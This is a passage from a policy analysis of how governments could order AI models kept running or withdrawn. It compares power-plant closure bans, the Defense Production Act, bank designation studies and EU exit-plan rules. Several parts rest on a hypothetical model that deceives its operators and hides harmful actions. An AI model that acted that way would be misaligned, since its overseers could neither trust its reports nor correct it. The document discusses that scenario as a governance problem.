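The history of copper telephone networks suggests another objection to a utility regime, at least one that included a duty to continue service. By mid-2024 the United States had only 18 million traditional telephone lines, compared with 64.5 million internet-based phone subscriptions, yet carriers were still spending money on old networks that they needed permission to close. AI developers replace their models far more often than carriers replace networks, sometimes within months, and a newer version may fix faults in the one before. Under a strict obligation to serve, a developer could have to keep running a model it already considered less safe than its successor because a few hospitals had not yet switched.

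## Government orders that keep infrastructure running

In Germany and the United States, energy officials can forbid a company to close a power plant if they study the grid and conclude that it needs the plant. Both countries have done this to plants whose owners had already decided to close them.

### Germany's ban on closing needed plants

Section 13b of Germany's Energy Industry Act requires owners of power plants of 10 megawatts or more to give at least 12 months' notice before closing one. They must notify the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and the transmission system operator, which runs the region's high-voltage network. The network operator then examines whether the plant is "system relevant", meaning that closing it would probably pose a significant danger to the security or reliability of the electricity supply and that no other reasonable measure would remove that danger.

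If the owner of a power plant of at least 50 megawatts wants to close it permanently, the network operator sends its finding to the German regulator, which must approve the finding if the plant meets the test. Once the finding is approved, the owner may not close the plant. If the regulator does not decide within three months of receiving complete documents, the finding generally counts as approved and the plant has to stay open. In the United States, by contrast, a phone company may stop its service if the FCC does not respond.

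An approval should normally last no longer than 24 months, unless the network operator shows a longer need. In return, the owner recovers its costs under section 13c. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Electricity grid reserve capacity requirements confirmed* (2026) explains that these plants may run only when the network operators instruct them to, and that network tariffs fund them, so electricity customers pay for plants that mostly stand idle.

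Germany introduced this grid reserve as a temporary measure until new power lines were built, but still needs it. In May 2025 the reserve held about 8,800 megawatts, according to the regulator's figures in Statista's *Elektrische Netto-Nennleistung der Kraftwerke außerhalb des Strommarktes nach Energieträger in Deutschland* (2026). Some of the plants in the reserve entered it under other rules, such as the law that phases out coal.

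The German ban applies only while continued operation is "technically and legally possible", so the duty to stay open ends if another authority lawfully forbids the plant to run. The same clause would be valuable in a law on AI, because a recall under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act would then override any duty to keep a model running. The clause would not help a developer that wanted to stop on its own judgement, before any authority had ordered it to.

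### The American emergency power

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is much faster. The energy secretary can use it in wartime, or after determining that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or facilities, or "other causes". The secretary can then order whatever temporary generation "in its judgment will best meet the emergency" (quoted in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*, 2026). The Act does not require notice, a hearing or prior designation of the plant.

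An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Until 2025, the department mostly used this power for short crises such as blackouts after storms. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*, Michigan's attorney general said the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement unless the utility or a local government body asked it to.

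### The Campbell plant

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, can produce 1,560 megawatts. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025. The company had spent several years arranging replacements, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, which runs the grid across 15 states, had both approved the plan. Inside Climate News reports that the closure was part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040.

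On 23 May 2025, eight days before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered MISO and the company to keep the plant available. The order cited a summer forecast of possible shortfalls and a MISO presentation on its capacity auction results, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2025). So the department used MISO's own planning figures to justify keeping open a plant that MISO had agreed could close. By the second order, the department had determined that running the plant was "necessary to best meet the emergency" (Department of Energy, *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, 2026).

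| Order | In force | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First | May to August 2025 | Michigan and environmental groups sue |
| Second | August to November 2025 | Opponents ask the department to reconsider |
| Third | November 2025 to February 2026 | The department defends its second order |
| Fourth | 17 February to 18 May 2026 | The appeals court hears the case |
| Fifth | 19 May to 16 August 2026 | No ruling yet |
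| Sixth | August to November 2026 | The court rejects the first order |
| Seventh | 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027 | The government's request for a rehearing is pending |

When the seventh order expires, the plant will have stayed open for more than 20 months past its closing date. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Secretary Chris Wright says that keeping such plants available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. The department also cites a joint report by FERC and the grid's reliability bodies on the previous winter, when a severe storm showed the need for plants that can run on demand. But the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee joined a court brief arguing that the first order was unnecessary, according to *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's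 intervention* (Olson, Sercy and Norris, 2026).

### What it cost and who paid

Consumers Energy spent $29 million in the first 38 days, or about $760,000 a day, Utility Dive reported. By November 2026 it had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

The net cost is disputed. At the court hearing in May 2026, the company's lawyer put it at $43 million. Three days later, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant over a year* (2026) put it at $180 million, citing company filings. The fund is one of the challengers, so it has a reason to choose the higher number. The company also earns money from the electricity it sells, so any figure depends on what the accountants subtract from the costs.

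Electricity customers pay the difference. In August 2025, FERC decided to spread the cost over MISO's northern and central regions, rejecting calls to charge only Michigan or to include the south. It has since allowed two other utilities with delayed coal plant closures to spread their costs across 11 states, according to RTO Insider's *EL26-38*. FERC left open whether customers would get refunds if the department's order were overturned.

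Spreading the cost made each customer's share small and affected who fought the order. Consumers Energy joined the case on the government's side to protect its right to recover its costs, and left the challenge to three states and a group of environmental organisations. An AI developer that was sure of payment might also comply without contesting the order, leaving the challenge to people who know far less about the model.

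Some owners did object. CenterPoint, which owns the Culley coal plant in Indiana, asked the department not to renew its order because the plant was inefficient and increasingly unreliable. The department renewed it anyway, according to a press release from the campaigners carried in CleanTechnica's *In Court, Sierra Club & Earthjustice Argue Against the Illegal Coal Plant* (2026).

### The court ruling and the seventh order

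On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. It held that section 202(c) covers only a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires the department itself to act immediately. States normally decide which plants open and close, so the department may step in only when states, utilities and grid operators cannot or will not respond. The court wrote that the department's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

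In late October the department asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the Act does not require it to "subordinate, delay, or defer" to states or utilities (Cedar News, *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*, 2026). A group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, saying the ruling limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Such a ruling doesn't normally take effect while a rehearing request is pending, and the department issued the seventh order on 13 November.

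The first order had been out of force for more than a year when the court vacated it. That is discouraging for anyone relying on the courts to undo an order to keep a dangerous model running. Judges can suspend an order within hours if the danger is plain enough, but in this case the challengers' objections never closed the plant.

The ruling would still help a developer if Congress created a similar power for AI. A court that followed it would ask whether hospitals and state health departments could cope on their own before letting a federal department intervene. If the model had several good substitutes, the department would probably lose eventually.

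### Contracts instead of orders

Grid operators have a gentler tool, the reliability-must-run contract. When an owner gives notice that it wants to close a plant, the grid operator studies whether the local network can run reliably without it. If it can't, the owner and the operator agree on terms for keeping the plant open, usually until new power lines or other plants can replace it. FERC must approve the terms. For example, the owner of the Brandon Shores coal plant near Baltimore agreed to keep it open until 2029 while new lines are built.

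Some grid operators have rules that let them hold a plant open, but PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, cannot force an owner to sign one of these contracts. An owner that can refuse has the stronger bargaining position and may ask for a high price, because the grid operator has just announced that it needs the plant. Where owners cannot refuse, the operator has the advantage, and they have to argue about their costs before FERC.

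People also argue over the bill long afterwards. MISO, which calls these plants "system support resources", had to repay Wisconsin utilities after changing how it divided the cost of three plants in northern Michigan, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Upholds MISO’s White Pine, Escanaba Refunds*.

This kind of contract could suit an AI model that its developer wants to retire for commercial reasons. The hospitals could pay for six more months of the old version while they test the new one. It is less suitable for a dangerous model, because negotiation takes weeks and a developer worried about harm to patients should not be haggling over price. But a contract signed in advance could include the same exception for serious danger that an approval rule for AI would need.

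### The Defense Production Act

Section 202(c) covers electricity, not software. The closest American equivalent for computing and AI is the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress has to renew periodically. Under section 101, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other work, if this is necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense". The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026.

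Presidents have used the Act before to keep a supply going. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, gas suppliers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric because they doubted it could pay. President Clinton ordered them to continue, and President Bush briefly extended the order. The order relied partly on a clause about energy supplies, and the Act has no similar clause for software.

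No court has settled how far the Act applies to AI. It covers "materials, services, and facilities". Data centres are fairly clearly facilities, and renting out computing looks like a service, but a model is harder to classify. The Act defines services broadly enough to include work needed for national defence programmes, so the government could argue that answering requests from a ministry's software is a service. The developer could answer that Congress wrote the Act for factories with full order books. A priority order determines which customer is served first, so it is a poor fit for a developer that has stopped serving everyone.

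The government probably has the better reading of the Act, which lets the president require performance from anyone "capable" of it. A developer that still has the model's weights and access to machines can restart the model in an afternoon. An order to keep offering an existing model on existing terms would be the easiest to defend. An order to retrain the model or remove its safeguards would require the company to make something new and would raise harder constitutional questions about compelled speech.

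James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argued in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) that the Defense Production Act could help develop and govern AI if Congress updated it. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering section to make developers report on their largest training runs. Critics called this a misuse of a law about production. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

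Whether a developer can refuse an order to keep a model running could depend on when it withdrew the model. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order for a service it does not perform. A developer that had already withdrawn the model from every customer could use that exception, although the department can direct it to accept the order anyway. The exception would not cover a developer that was still serving half its customers while its lawyers considered the evaluators' report. A developer that expects such an order therefore has a reason to withdraw the model completely and immediately.

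Designation matters here because the Act's definition of national defence includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". If a president named AI as a critical infrastructure sector, officials could more easily argue that keeping a model on was a matter of national defence, but they would still have no power to switch it off. The effect may be modest, since hospitals and banks are already in critical sectors and officials could make the same argument without the designation.

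The same Act could also make a withdrawal easier. If every hospital switched to a rival model at once, its provider might run short of computing power, and the government could use a priority order to put hospitals ahead of less urgent customers such as advertising agencies. Officials might hesitate less over a withdrawal if they knew they could issue such an order.

| | German section 13b | US section 202(c) | Must-run contract | Defense Production Act |
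|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Network operator and regulator | Energy secretary | Grid operator and owner, with FERC's approval | President, usually through a department |
| Finding needed | Closure would endanger supply and nothing else would help | An emergency exists | The local grid needs the plant | The order promotes national defence |
| Can the owner refuse? | No | No | In some regions | Only on limited grounds |
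| Usual duration | Up to 24 months, renewable | 90 days, renewable | Set by the contract | Set by the order |
| Who pays | Electricity customers | Electricity customers | Electricity customers | Whoever places the order |

### How far the comparison with power plants holds

Consumers Energy wanted to close the Campbell plant because other sources of electricity were cheaper and cleaner. Nobody thought the plant was working against its operators, and the danger officials cited was the loss of its output. In the 48-hour case, every further hour of using the model is dangerous. An official who ordered the developer to keep it running would spare hospitals a disruption but expose them to the danger the developer was trying to stop.

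Coal plants do cause harm while they run, and section 202(c) has rules for that. If a plant breaks environmental law by obeying an order, it is not treated as having violated that law. The energy secretary must try to limit the plant's operation to the hours the emergency requires, and must consult the responsible environmental agency before renewing the order. The agency can propose conditions to reduce the harm, but the secretary has the final say and can leave them out by explaining that they would prevent the order from addressing the emergency.

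This arrangement is defensible for pollution because officials can measure a chimney's emissions and estimate how many people they will hurt, but officials cannot do the same for a model that hides its actions. Limiting the model to the most essential hours would not help much, since it has access to the most important records during those hours.

Germany's reserve power plants, which stand idle until the network operator calls on them, are a better example to follow. A developer could similarly withdraw a model from all customers but keep its weights and some machines ready, so that officials could restore it for one hospital that had no other way to read its records. A person would have to check everything the model wrote, and the model should have no access to other software. This is still a poor option for a model that deceives its operators, but it is far safer than leaving the model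 on everywhere.

AI developers can also give the government less warning than a power plant's owner. Campbell's owner had planned the closure for years, so the department had time to prepare its order and issue it before the plant shut. A developer can withdraw a model before most officials learn of the plan, unless it consults widely first or withdraws the model in stages.

### If one agency wants the model off and another wants it on

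Suppose CISA asks the developer to withdraw the model, and the next morning the Pentagon, which uses the model to plan the movement of supplies, sends the developer a priority order to keep serving its account. No American statute determines which prevails. The developer would have stronger legal reasons to obey the Pentagon, because CISA has only made a request, while wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The Defense Production Act also gives companies some immunity from damages for obeying a priority order, which they would not get by complying with CISA's request.

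Bank regulators could still forbid banks to use the model, since the Pentagon's order covers only its own account. For any wider restriction, the two departments would have to take their dispute to the White House. The president has authority over both and could settle it quickly, or could leave it unsettled all weekend while advisers argued about whose evidence was better.

Other governments would have somewhat clearer answers. In Australia, the same minister authorises both directions to stop and directions to continue, so officials on each side would have to persuade that minister. In the EU, a national government could not lawfully make a developer keep selling a model that the Commission had validly withdrawn. But member states remain responsible for their own national security, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence, so a defence ministry could keep using the model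 after hospitals had lost access to it.

The agency that wants to keep the model running also has a practical advantage because it can usually say what would stop working. It might, for example, name 40 hospitals that would lose their record summaries on Monday. The agency that wants the model shut down has a report from outside evaluators, logs that may be incomplete and an estimate of harm that nobody can confirm yet. A president who has to decide quickly may well give more weight to the known disruption than to the unconfirmed harm.

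An order to keep a model available would not usually require anyone else to use it. A hospital manager who had read the evaluators' report could still cancel the agents' access keys on Saturday and have the clerks summarise records by hand again.

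## Whether designation signals that a provider will be protected

If hospitals and banks believe that a government would order an AI developer to keep a model running, they have less reason to pay for an alternative, even if no government ever gives that order. The fewer alternatives they have, the harder it becomes to withdraw the model. Economists have long studied a similar belief about banks, known as "too big to fail". Investors lend to a very large bank at low interest rates because they expect the state to rescue it. This helps the bank grow, which makes a rescue harder to refuse. Regulators have published a list of such banks since 2011, so researchers can test whether the list strengthened the belief.

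### How a label could deepen dependence

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI developers of similar quality, and the government has designated one of them as critical. Its manager reasons that officials will not let the designated developer disappear, signs with it, and cancels the budget for testing a second model. Other hospitals do the same. Three years later, an official who wants to withdraw the model finds that many more hospitals depend on it than when the government designated the developer.

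Any of these steps could fail to happen, so each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence in banking | Evidence for cloud and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors expect protection | Named banks borrow more cheaply once the list is out | Buyers cite designation when they choose a supplier |
| The provider grows | Named banks take business from similar unnamed banks | Designated providers win contracts from similar undesignated ones |
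| Dependence deepens | Fewer rivals can take over a named bank's services | Customers spend less on second suppliers and on practising a switch |
| Withdrawal becomes harder | Officials rescue a bank they would otherwise have closed | Officials leave on a service they would otherwise have stopped |

Nearly all the research concerns the first step. The later steps are harder to attribute to designation, because a cloud provider can also grow by being cheap and reliable.

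### What happened when regulators named the biggest banks

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its first official list of global systemically important banks on 4 November 2011. It named 29 banks whose failure could do serious damage to the world economy. The banks on the list faced closer supervision and would have to hold extra capital.

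Most researchers have used event studies. They estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the market, then compare that prediction with what the shares did around an announcement. If the market falls by 1%, the shares of a bank that usually move one and a half times as much should fall by 1.5%. If they rise by 0.5% instead, the bank has an "abnormal return" of 2%. The method detects only the effect of news, so if investors had already guessed which banks were on the list, publishing it wouldn't move share prices, however valuable the label was.

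The best-known support for the signalling argument is *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015), which examined the shares of the 300 largest banks in 52 countries around 12 announcements between 2008 and 2011. The new regulation lowered the value of the banks it covered, but being officially named partly offset the loss. The paper argues that the list ended investors' doubts about which banks had a government guarantee. A summary by the Swiss Finance Institute, *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015), adds that banks with more government ownership gained less from being named, as one would expect if investors already assumed that the state would support them.

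An earlier study found a large gain, but on a different date, 19 July 2011, when regulators published their method for choosing the banks. *The value of being a systemically important financial institution* (Bongini, Di Battista and Nieri, 2012) covers 70 large banks, including all 29 on the list. Over three trading days, the banks that later made the list had an average abnormal return of 5.06%, compared with 1.99% for the others. European banks on the list gained 7.26%, American banks 3.06% and Asian banks nothing.

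Those figures probably overstate the effect of the label. Europe had published its bank stress test results four days earlier, and Bongini and colleagues accept these as a possible cause of the gains. Euro-area leaders also agreed a second rescue for Greece on 21 July, the last of the three days. Both events were good news mainly for European banks, which gained the most.

Studies of the official list in November do not even agree on the direction of the effect.

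| Study | Banks | Named banks' shares around 4 November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Moenninghoff and colleagues | 300 largest in the world | Rose, offsetting part of the loss from regulation |
| Bongini and colleagues (2012) | 70 large banks | Fell 0.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues (2020), in *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* | 46 European banks | Fell 1.5%, not significantly different from other banks |
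| Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues (2019), in *On Becoming an O-SII* | 28 of the 29 named banks | Fell, and were still down five days later |

Part of the disagreement comes from the samples, since banks outside Europe drive much of the gain that Moenninghoff and colleagues found. The date also makes bank reactions hard to measure, because the Greek government faced a confidence vote that night. Most of the names were already expected, since the Financial Times had published a leaked list two years earlier, and 19 of its 24 banks were on the official one. *The importance of being systemically important financial institutions* (Bongini, Nieri and Pelagatti, 2015) later added the 2012 update and again found no uniform reaction. Investors mostly distinguished between banks that already had plenty of capital and banks that would have to raise more. *The value of being systemically important* (Kleinow,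 Nell and colleagues, 2014) found the weakest reactions to the most recent announcement it studied, so investors were probably learning less and less from the lists.

A slightly cleaner test comes from a European list, published in April 2016, of banks that matter within their own countries. Supervisors had chosen some of them by judgement, which investors could not easily predict. Andrieș and colleagues studied 54 of the banks and found that their shares fell by 1.04% on the day of publication but gained 3.26% over the seven trading days around it. The banks chosen by judgement fell further on the day and did better over the next five. This is consistent with investors noticing the cost of designation first and the protection afterwards, although three of the seven days came before the announcement. If the same pattern holds for technology providers, investors should learn more from British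 designations than from European ones, because the Treasury relies on judgement while the EU starts with a calculation.

### What lenders thought

Lenders are a better guide than shareholders to whether people expect a rescue, because a rescue repays lenders but can wipe out shareholders. Researchers track lenders' expectations through the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The price is given in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the amount insured per year.

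Bellia and colleagues found the clearest effect in the leaked lists. When the Financial Times republished its list in November 2010, the cost of insuring ordinary bank debt rose by 3.7 basis points for listed banks and 18.8 for unlisted ones. Ireland's debt crisis was getting worse that week, which probably hurt smaller banks regardless of the list. Reactions to the official lists from 2011 to 2017 were mixed.

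They also looked at banks that dropped off the list. In 2015 and 2017, the cost of insuring a dropped bank's debt rose by 1 to 3 basis points a day over three days, relative to similar banks whose status had not changed. Lenders apparently saw some value in the status. But only one bank in the sample left the list in each of those years (BBVA in 2015 and BPCE in 2017), and in 2012 the riskier debt of dropped banks became cheaper to insure.

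The effect of size is much larger. *The influence of systemic importance indicators on banks' credit default swap spreads* puts the cost of insuring against default by banks that investors considered too big to fail 44 to 80 basis points below that of other banks. A bank that could borrow half a percentage point more cheaply would save €50 million a year on €10 billion of debt. The study also suggests that investors paid more attention to a bank's total assets than to whether it was on the official list. *Understanding the funding cost differences* found a moderate advantage for the largest American banks between 2002 and 2011. The first official list appeared near the end of that period, so investors evidently did not need it to identify the largest banks.

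They may also have been more sceptical about rescues than the credit rating agencies. *Credit ratings as indicators of implicit government support* found that, for the largest American banks, market prices implied ratings two to three notches lower than the agencies' ratings, which assumed government help.

The reforms were meant to make rescues less likely. The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation found that they had made large banks stronger and easier to wind down, though gaps remained. But Schich and Toader (2017), whose result Bellia and colleagues report, found no evidence that the credit rating boost from expected state support had fallen more for listed banks than for others. Neither result isolates the effect of publishing the list, because it arrived together with capital rules and plans for closing failing banks. *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too-Big-to-Fail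 Problem?* says of the reforms as a whole that "a definitive answer remains elusive".

Goel, Lewrick and Mathur found in *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?* that less profitable banks shrank when they faced higher capital requirements, while more profitable ones kept expanding. The largest cloud providers are very profitable, so light duties are unlikely to slow their growth.

The banking research modestly supports the signalling argument. Designation probably had some value to some banks, but far less than their size did, and it often cost them more than it was worth.

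### MetLife's lawsuit

MetLife, a large American insurer, went to court to remove its designation, which suggests that designation is not mainly a promise of protection, since companies would want one. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which later declined to designate cloud providers, designated MetLife as systemically important. This put the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and exposed it to stricter capital rules. MetLife sued the next month, arguing among other things that the extra costs would put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

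In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal judge struck down MetLife's designation because the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely the company was to get into serious trouble, and had refused to consider what designation would cost it. MetLife's shares rose by about 5% that day. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. General Electric sold most of its finance business, and the council then removed that company's designation.

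The insurer AIG, by contrast, said in 2013 that it welcomed its designation. The government had rescued AIG five years earlier, so the company had little independence left to defend and perhaps more to gain from looking well supervised.

MetLife's lawsuit is good evidence that designation burdened its shareholders more than it benefited them. It is weaker evidence that designation had no benefit, because a company can dislike a status that its customers find reassuring. Moenninghoff and colleagues found much the same in banks, where designation had some value but the regulation cost more.

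In banking, the costs of designation, such as extra capital, helped to cancel out any advantage from the label. Technology regimes impose much lighter burdens. Neither DORA nor the British regime makes a cloud provider hold extra capital, and a designated provider mostly has to manage its risks, run tests and answer regulators' questions. Even a weak signal of protection might therefore be worth more to the provider than the cost of complying.

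### What a rescue would mean for a cloud or a model

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft lack the protections that banks have, and designation does not create them. Deposit insurance repays ordinary savers when a bank fails, and central banks lend to sound banks that run short of cash. Governments also rescued many banks in 2008, which gives their lenders some reason to expect a rescue in another crisis.

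Bank rescues are also a poor comparison because they make sure that creditors get their money back, not that every service continues. A rescued bank may still close its trading desk or sell its insurance arm. A government could likewise lend money to a failing AI developer on the condition that it shut down its most dangerous model. A hospital could therefore lose the model it uses even if it correctly took designation as a sign that the developer would survive.

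For emergency withdrawal, the relevant expectation is about shutdown rather than bankruptcy. Customers might believe that regulators would never dare to stop a service they had officially called critical. This belief would mainly affect how hospitals and banks prepare. It would barely affect share prices or the price of default insurance, so the banking studies cannot rule it out. The studies do suggest that customers would judge mainly by a provider's size, and every bank already knew that it relied on Amazon or Microsoft before a regulator listed those companies.

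In the 48-hour case, only the two clouds are designated, not the model's developer. Withdrawing the model alone would leave both clouds running, so it would not contradict their designation. The risk is that customers, such as a bank's purchasing manager, may assume that every product in a designated cloud's catalogue has some official protection, including a model from a company that no regulator oversees.

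Designating the developer itself would make the case more like banking, because an AI developer that depends on outside investors needs cheaper funding far more than Amazon does. If those investors took the designation as a promise of protection, the developer could raise money more cheaply and use it to cut prices and attract more hospitals.

### What a provider may say about its status

British regulators seem to have anticipated the problem. Under the PRA Rulebook (2025), a critical third party must not suggest that designation or oversight means any regulator has approved or endorsed it. It also must not suggest in any communication that, because of its status, "a firm or anyone else" would gain an advantage by using it rather than an undesignated provider. It must take reasonable steps to stop anyone acting on its behalf from doing so.

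A provider may still say that the Treasury has designated it and name the services that regulators oversee, if the statement is fair, clear and not misleading. So "we are a critical third party" is allowed, but "choose us, we are overseen by the Bank of England" is probably not. A salesperson who told a hospital that the government could never let the service go down would also break the rule, because "anyone else" in the rule includes hospitals.

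The restriction is sensible but awkward, because designation does give customers useful information. The same rules require a CTP to share its resilience test results, an annual self-assessment and the longest disruption it considers tolerable with the financial firms that use its systemic services. A bank may therefore prefer a designated provider because it knows more about it, rather than because it expects a rescue. That preference would still concentrate more business in the same few companies.

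The rule also binds only the provider. In its July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the government said that designation would help ensure that critical services "remain resilient". A customer could easily take that as a reason to choose a designated provider, an impression the provider itself is not allowed to give. The Next Web's headline, *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’*, is accurate, but a hurried reader will see that the companies are indispensable and miss that the regulators refuse to endorse them.

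To counter the impression that designated providers will be protected, the regulators state that designation is not authorisation. The FCA adds that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for problems. This helps a bank, whose supervisor can ask to see the plan, more than a hospital, which may never see the FCA's press release.

DORA has no comparable advertising rule. It also lets providers apply for designation, which would be strange if designation brought only burdens. A company might apply because its banking customers want a supplier that European authorities already examine, or because its larger competitors are on the list. An application from an AI developer would be a fairly strong sign that designation had commercial value.

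Removing a provider from the list also sends a signal. If the Treasury removed a provider because banks had found good substitutes, customers might think officials had lost confidence in it, even though the removal would be good news about the financial system. The bank data give little reason to expect a panic, since lenders' reactions to removal were small and varied in direction. But removal would be a poor way to prepare for an emergency withdrawal, because British regulators can give directions only to designated providers. Regulators would do better to say publicly, while the provider is still on the list, that they may order one of its services to stop.

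### How providers responded

None of the first four British CTPs followed MetLife's example in their statements for the Treasury's announcement. Microsoft called its designation "a new chapter" in its relationship with the UK government and promised to comply. Amazon and Oracle said they supported the authorities' aims, and Oracle also mentioned helping the government speed up innovation and economic growth. Google was the most guarded, saying the regime could increase trust "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement".

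Statements in a government press release are bound to be polite, and a company that objected could have done so privately beforehand. Still, the four companies had little reason to object, because the duties resemble work that large cloud providers already do for their banking customers, and the other companies the Treasury was likely to designate were mostly their competitors. Their calm response fits the view that designation adds little burden, but it does not show that they expect protection.

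Customer data cannot yet show whether designation signals protection. The three largest cloud providers' market share seems to have grown between the British regulators' 2024 and 2026 surveys, but the categories and the mix of firms changed, and the first British designations came only in July 2026. Share prices will not help much either, because British finance brings in a small part of Amazon's or Microsoft's revenue. Even a valuable designation would move their share prices too little to distinguish from ordinary daily changes.

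The EU's contract registers could provide a much better test. Supervisors could compare providers that barely met the thresholds in November 2025 with providers that narrowly missed them, to see which group won more contracts over the next two years. If the designated group won more, supervisors could ask its new customers whether they had kept a second supplier.

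## Exit plans, substitutes and rehearsals

A bank that pays for a second supplier can use it in an emergency only if it has also tested it and practised switching to it. An official considering a withdrawal order needs to know how many banks and hospitals have done this. Financial regulators have long required firms to plan for leaving their suppliers, but mostly for moves that take months.

### What DORA makes financial firms prepare

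Article 28 of the EU's DORA requires a financial firm to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, the firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must also:

- write a comprehensive exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically
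- identify alternatives, which can be another provider or its own staff and machines
- plan how to remove its data from the old provider and transfer it securely
- have contingency measures that keep the business running in the meantime

The strategy has to cover a provider's failure, a decline in quality, and any material risk to the "appropriate and continuous deployment" of the service. A bank can hardly deploy a model appropriately if the model hides harmful actions, so a supervisor could reasonably expect the strategy to cover that case. But a bank can't realistically leave a provider over a weekend without any disruption, so it needs to decide in advance which disruptions it would accept in an emergency.

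These duties apply whether or not the provider is designated. If a bank's payment screening depends on a small AI developer that no regulator oversees, the bank still needs a plan for leaving it. Designation adds oversight of the provider's side of the move. Under Article 33(3)(f), the Lead Overseer assesses whether a designated provider's tools for moving data and applications let customers actually use their right to terminate. It can then recommend changes. For example, it could recommend that a cloud provider give each bank a single control that blocks a chosen model across all the bank's accounts. The provider could decline, but large banks could still demand the control in their next contracts.

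Supervisors know less about these plans than they might need to. The register of contracts records whether a firm has an up-to-date exit plan, how substitutable the provider is and whether the firm could bring the service in-house, according to Projective Group's *The DORA Register of Information*. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* notes that the register omits the migration steps and test results. An official could therefore use it to find out how many banks have an exit plan, but not how many have tested one.

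Hospitals have weaker duties. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires larger hospitals to plan for continuity and manage supplier risks, but it does not require a tested plan for leaving each supplier.

### The British stressed exit

In a 2021 statement on outsourcing, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) distinguished between two ways of leaving a supplier. A bank may leave for commercial reasons, with time to prepare and the supplier's help, or it may have to leave because the supplier has failed or become insolvent. The PRA calls the second a "stressed exit" and has no preferred method for it, as long as the bank's important services continue.

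An emergency withdrawal is more like a stressed exit than an orderly transfer, because the bank has to cope without the supplier. But some of the usual remedies would be dangerous for AI. The PRA suggests temporary measures such as escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy of the supplier's technology so that customers can keep using it. That works well if the software is sound and its supplier goes bankrupt. But if the authorities have withdrawn a model because it deceives its operators, a bank that activates its escrow copy will restart the system they are trying to stop. Banks therefore need separate plans for losing the developer and for losing trust in the model.

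The British rules for CTPs would help directly because they also require a CTP to prepare for the termination of any of its systemic services, whatever the reason, and to support an orderly transfer to another provider or to the customer. This includes termination ordered by a regulator. However, the duty covers only systemic services to financial firms, and a CTP could comply by planning for the loss of a whole service without considering the removal of one model.

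### The Data Act's timetable

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers in every sector, hospitals as well as banks, a right to switch that does not depend on designation.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2024 | The Act enters into force, and providers may charge for switching only what it costs them |
| 12 September 2025 | The switching rules begin to apply |
| 12 January 2027 | Providers may no longer charge for switching |

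A provider can demand at most two months' notice. The switch must then be complete within 30 days, or within seven months if the provider can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. A hospital that gives notice on 12 January 2027 might have to wait until 12 October. The provider must keep the service running in the meantime, which suits a customer changing suppliers but not one that needs a dangerous service shut off.

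The Act could still help indirectly. If leaving is cheaper, more hospitals may rehearse it or split their work between two clouds. However, when a customer uses two clouds in parallel, a provider can still charge what it costs to transfer data between them, so keeping a second cloud on standby will not be free.

It is less clear how much the Act helps a customer change AI models. The Act probably covers a model offered online. The customer can take its own inputs and outputs but has no right to the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on its own examples, can take the examples but probably not the resulting weights.

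### How hard banks think it would be to leave

The best figures on substitutability come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which collects outsourcing registers from the banks it supervises. Its *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 banks and 10,427 contracts in which outside providers support critical functions. About half involve time-critical work. The banks judged that they could not bring 20% of the services in-house and could not replace 5% at all.

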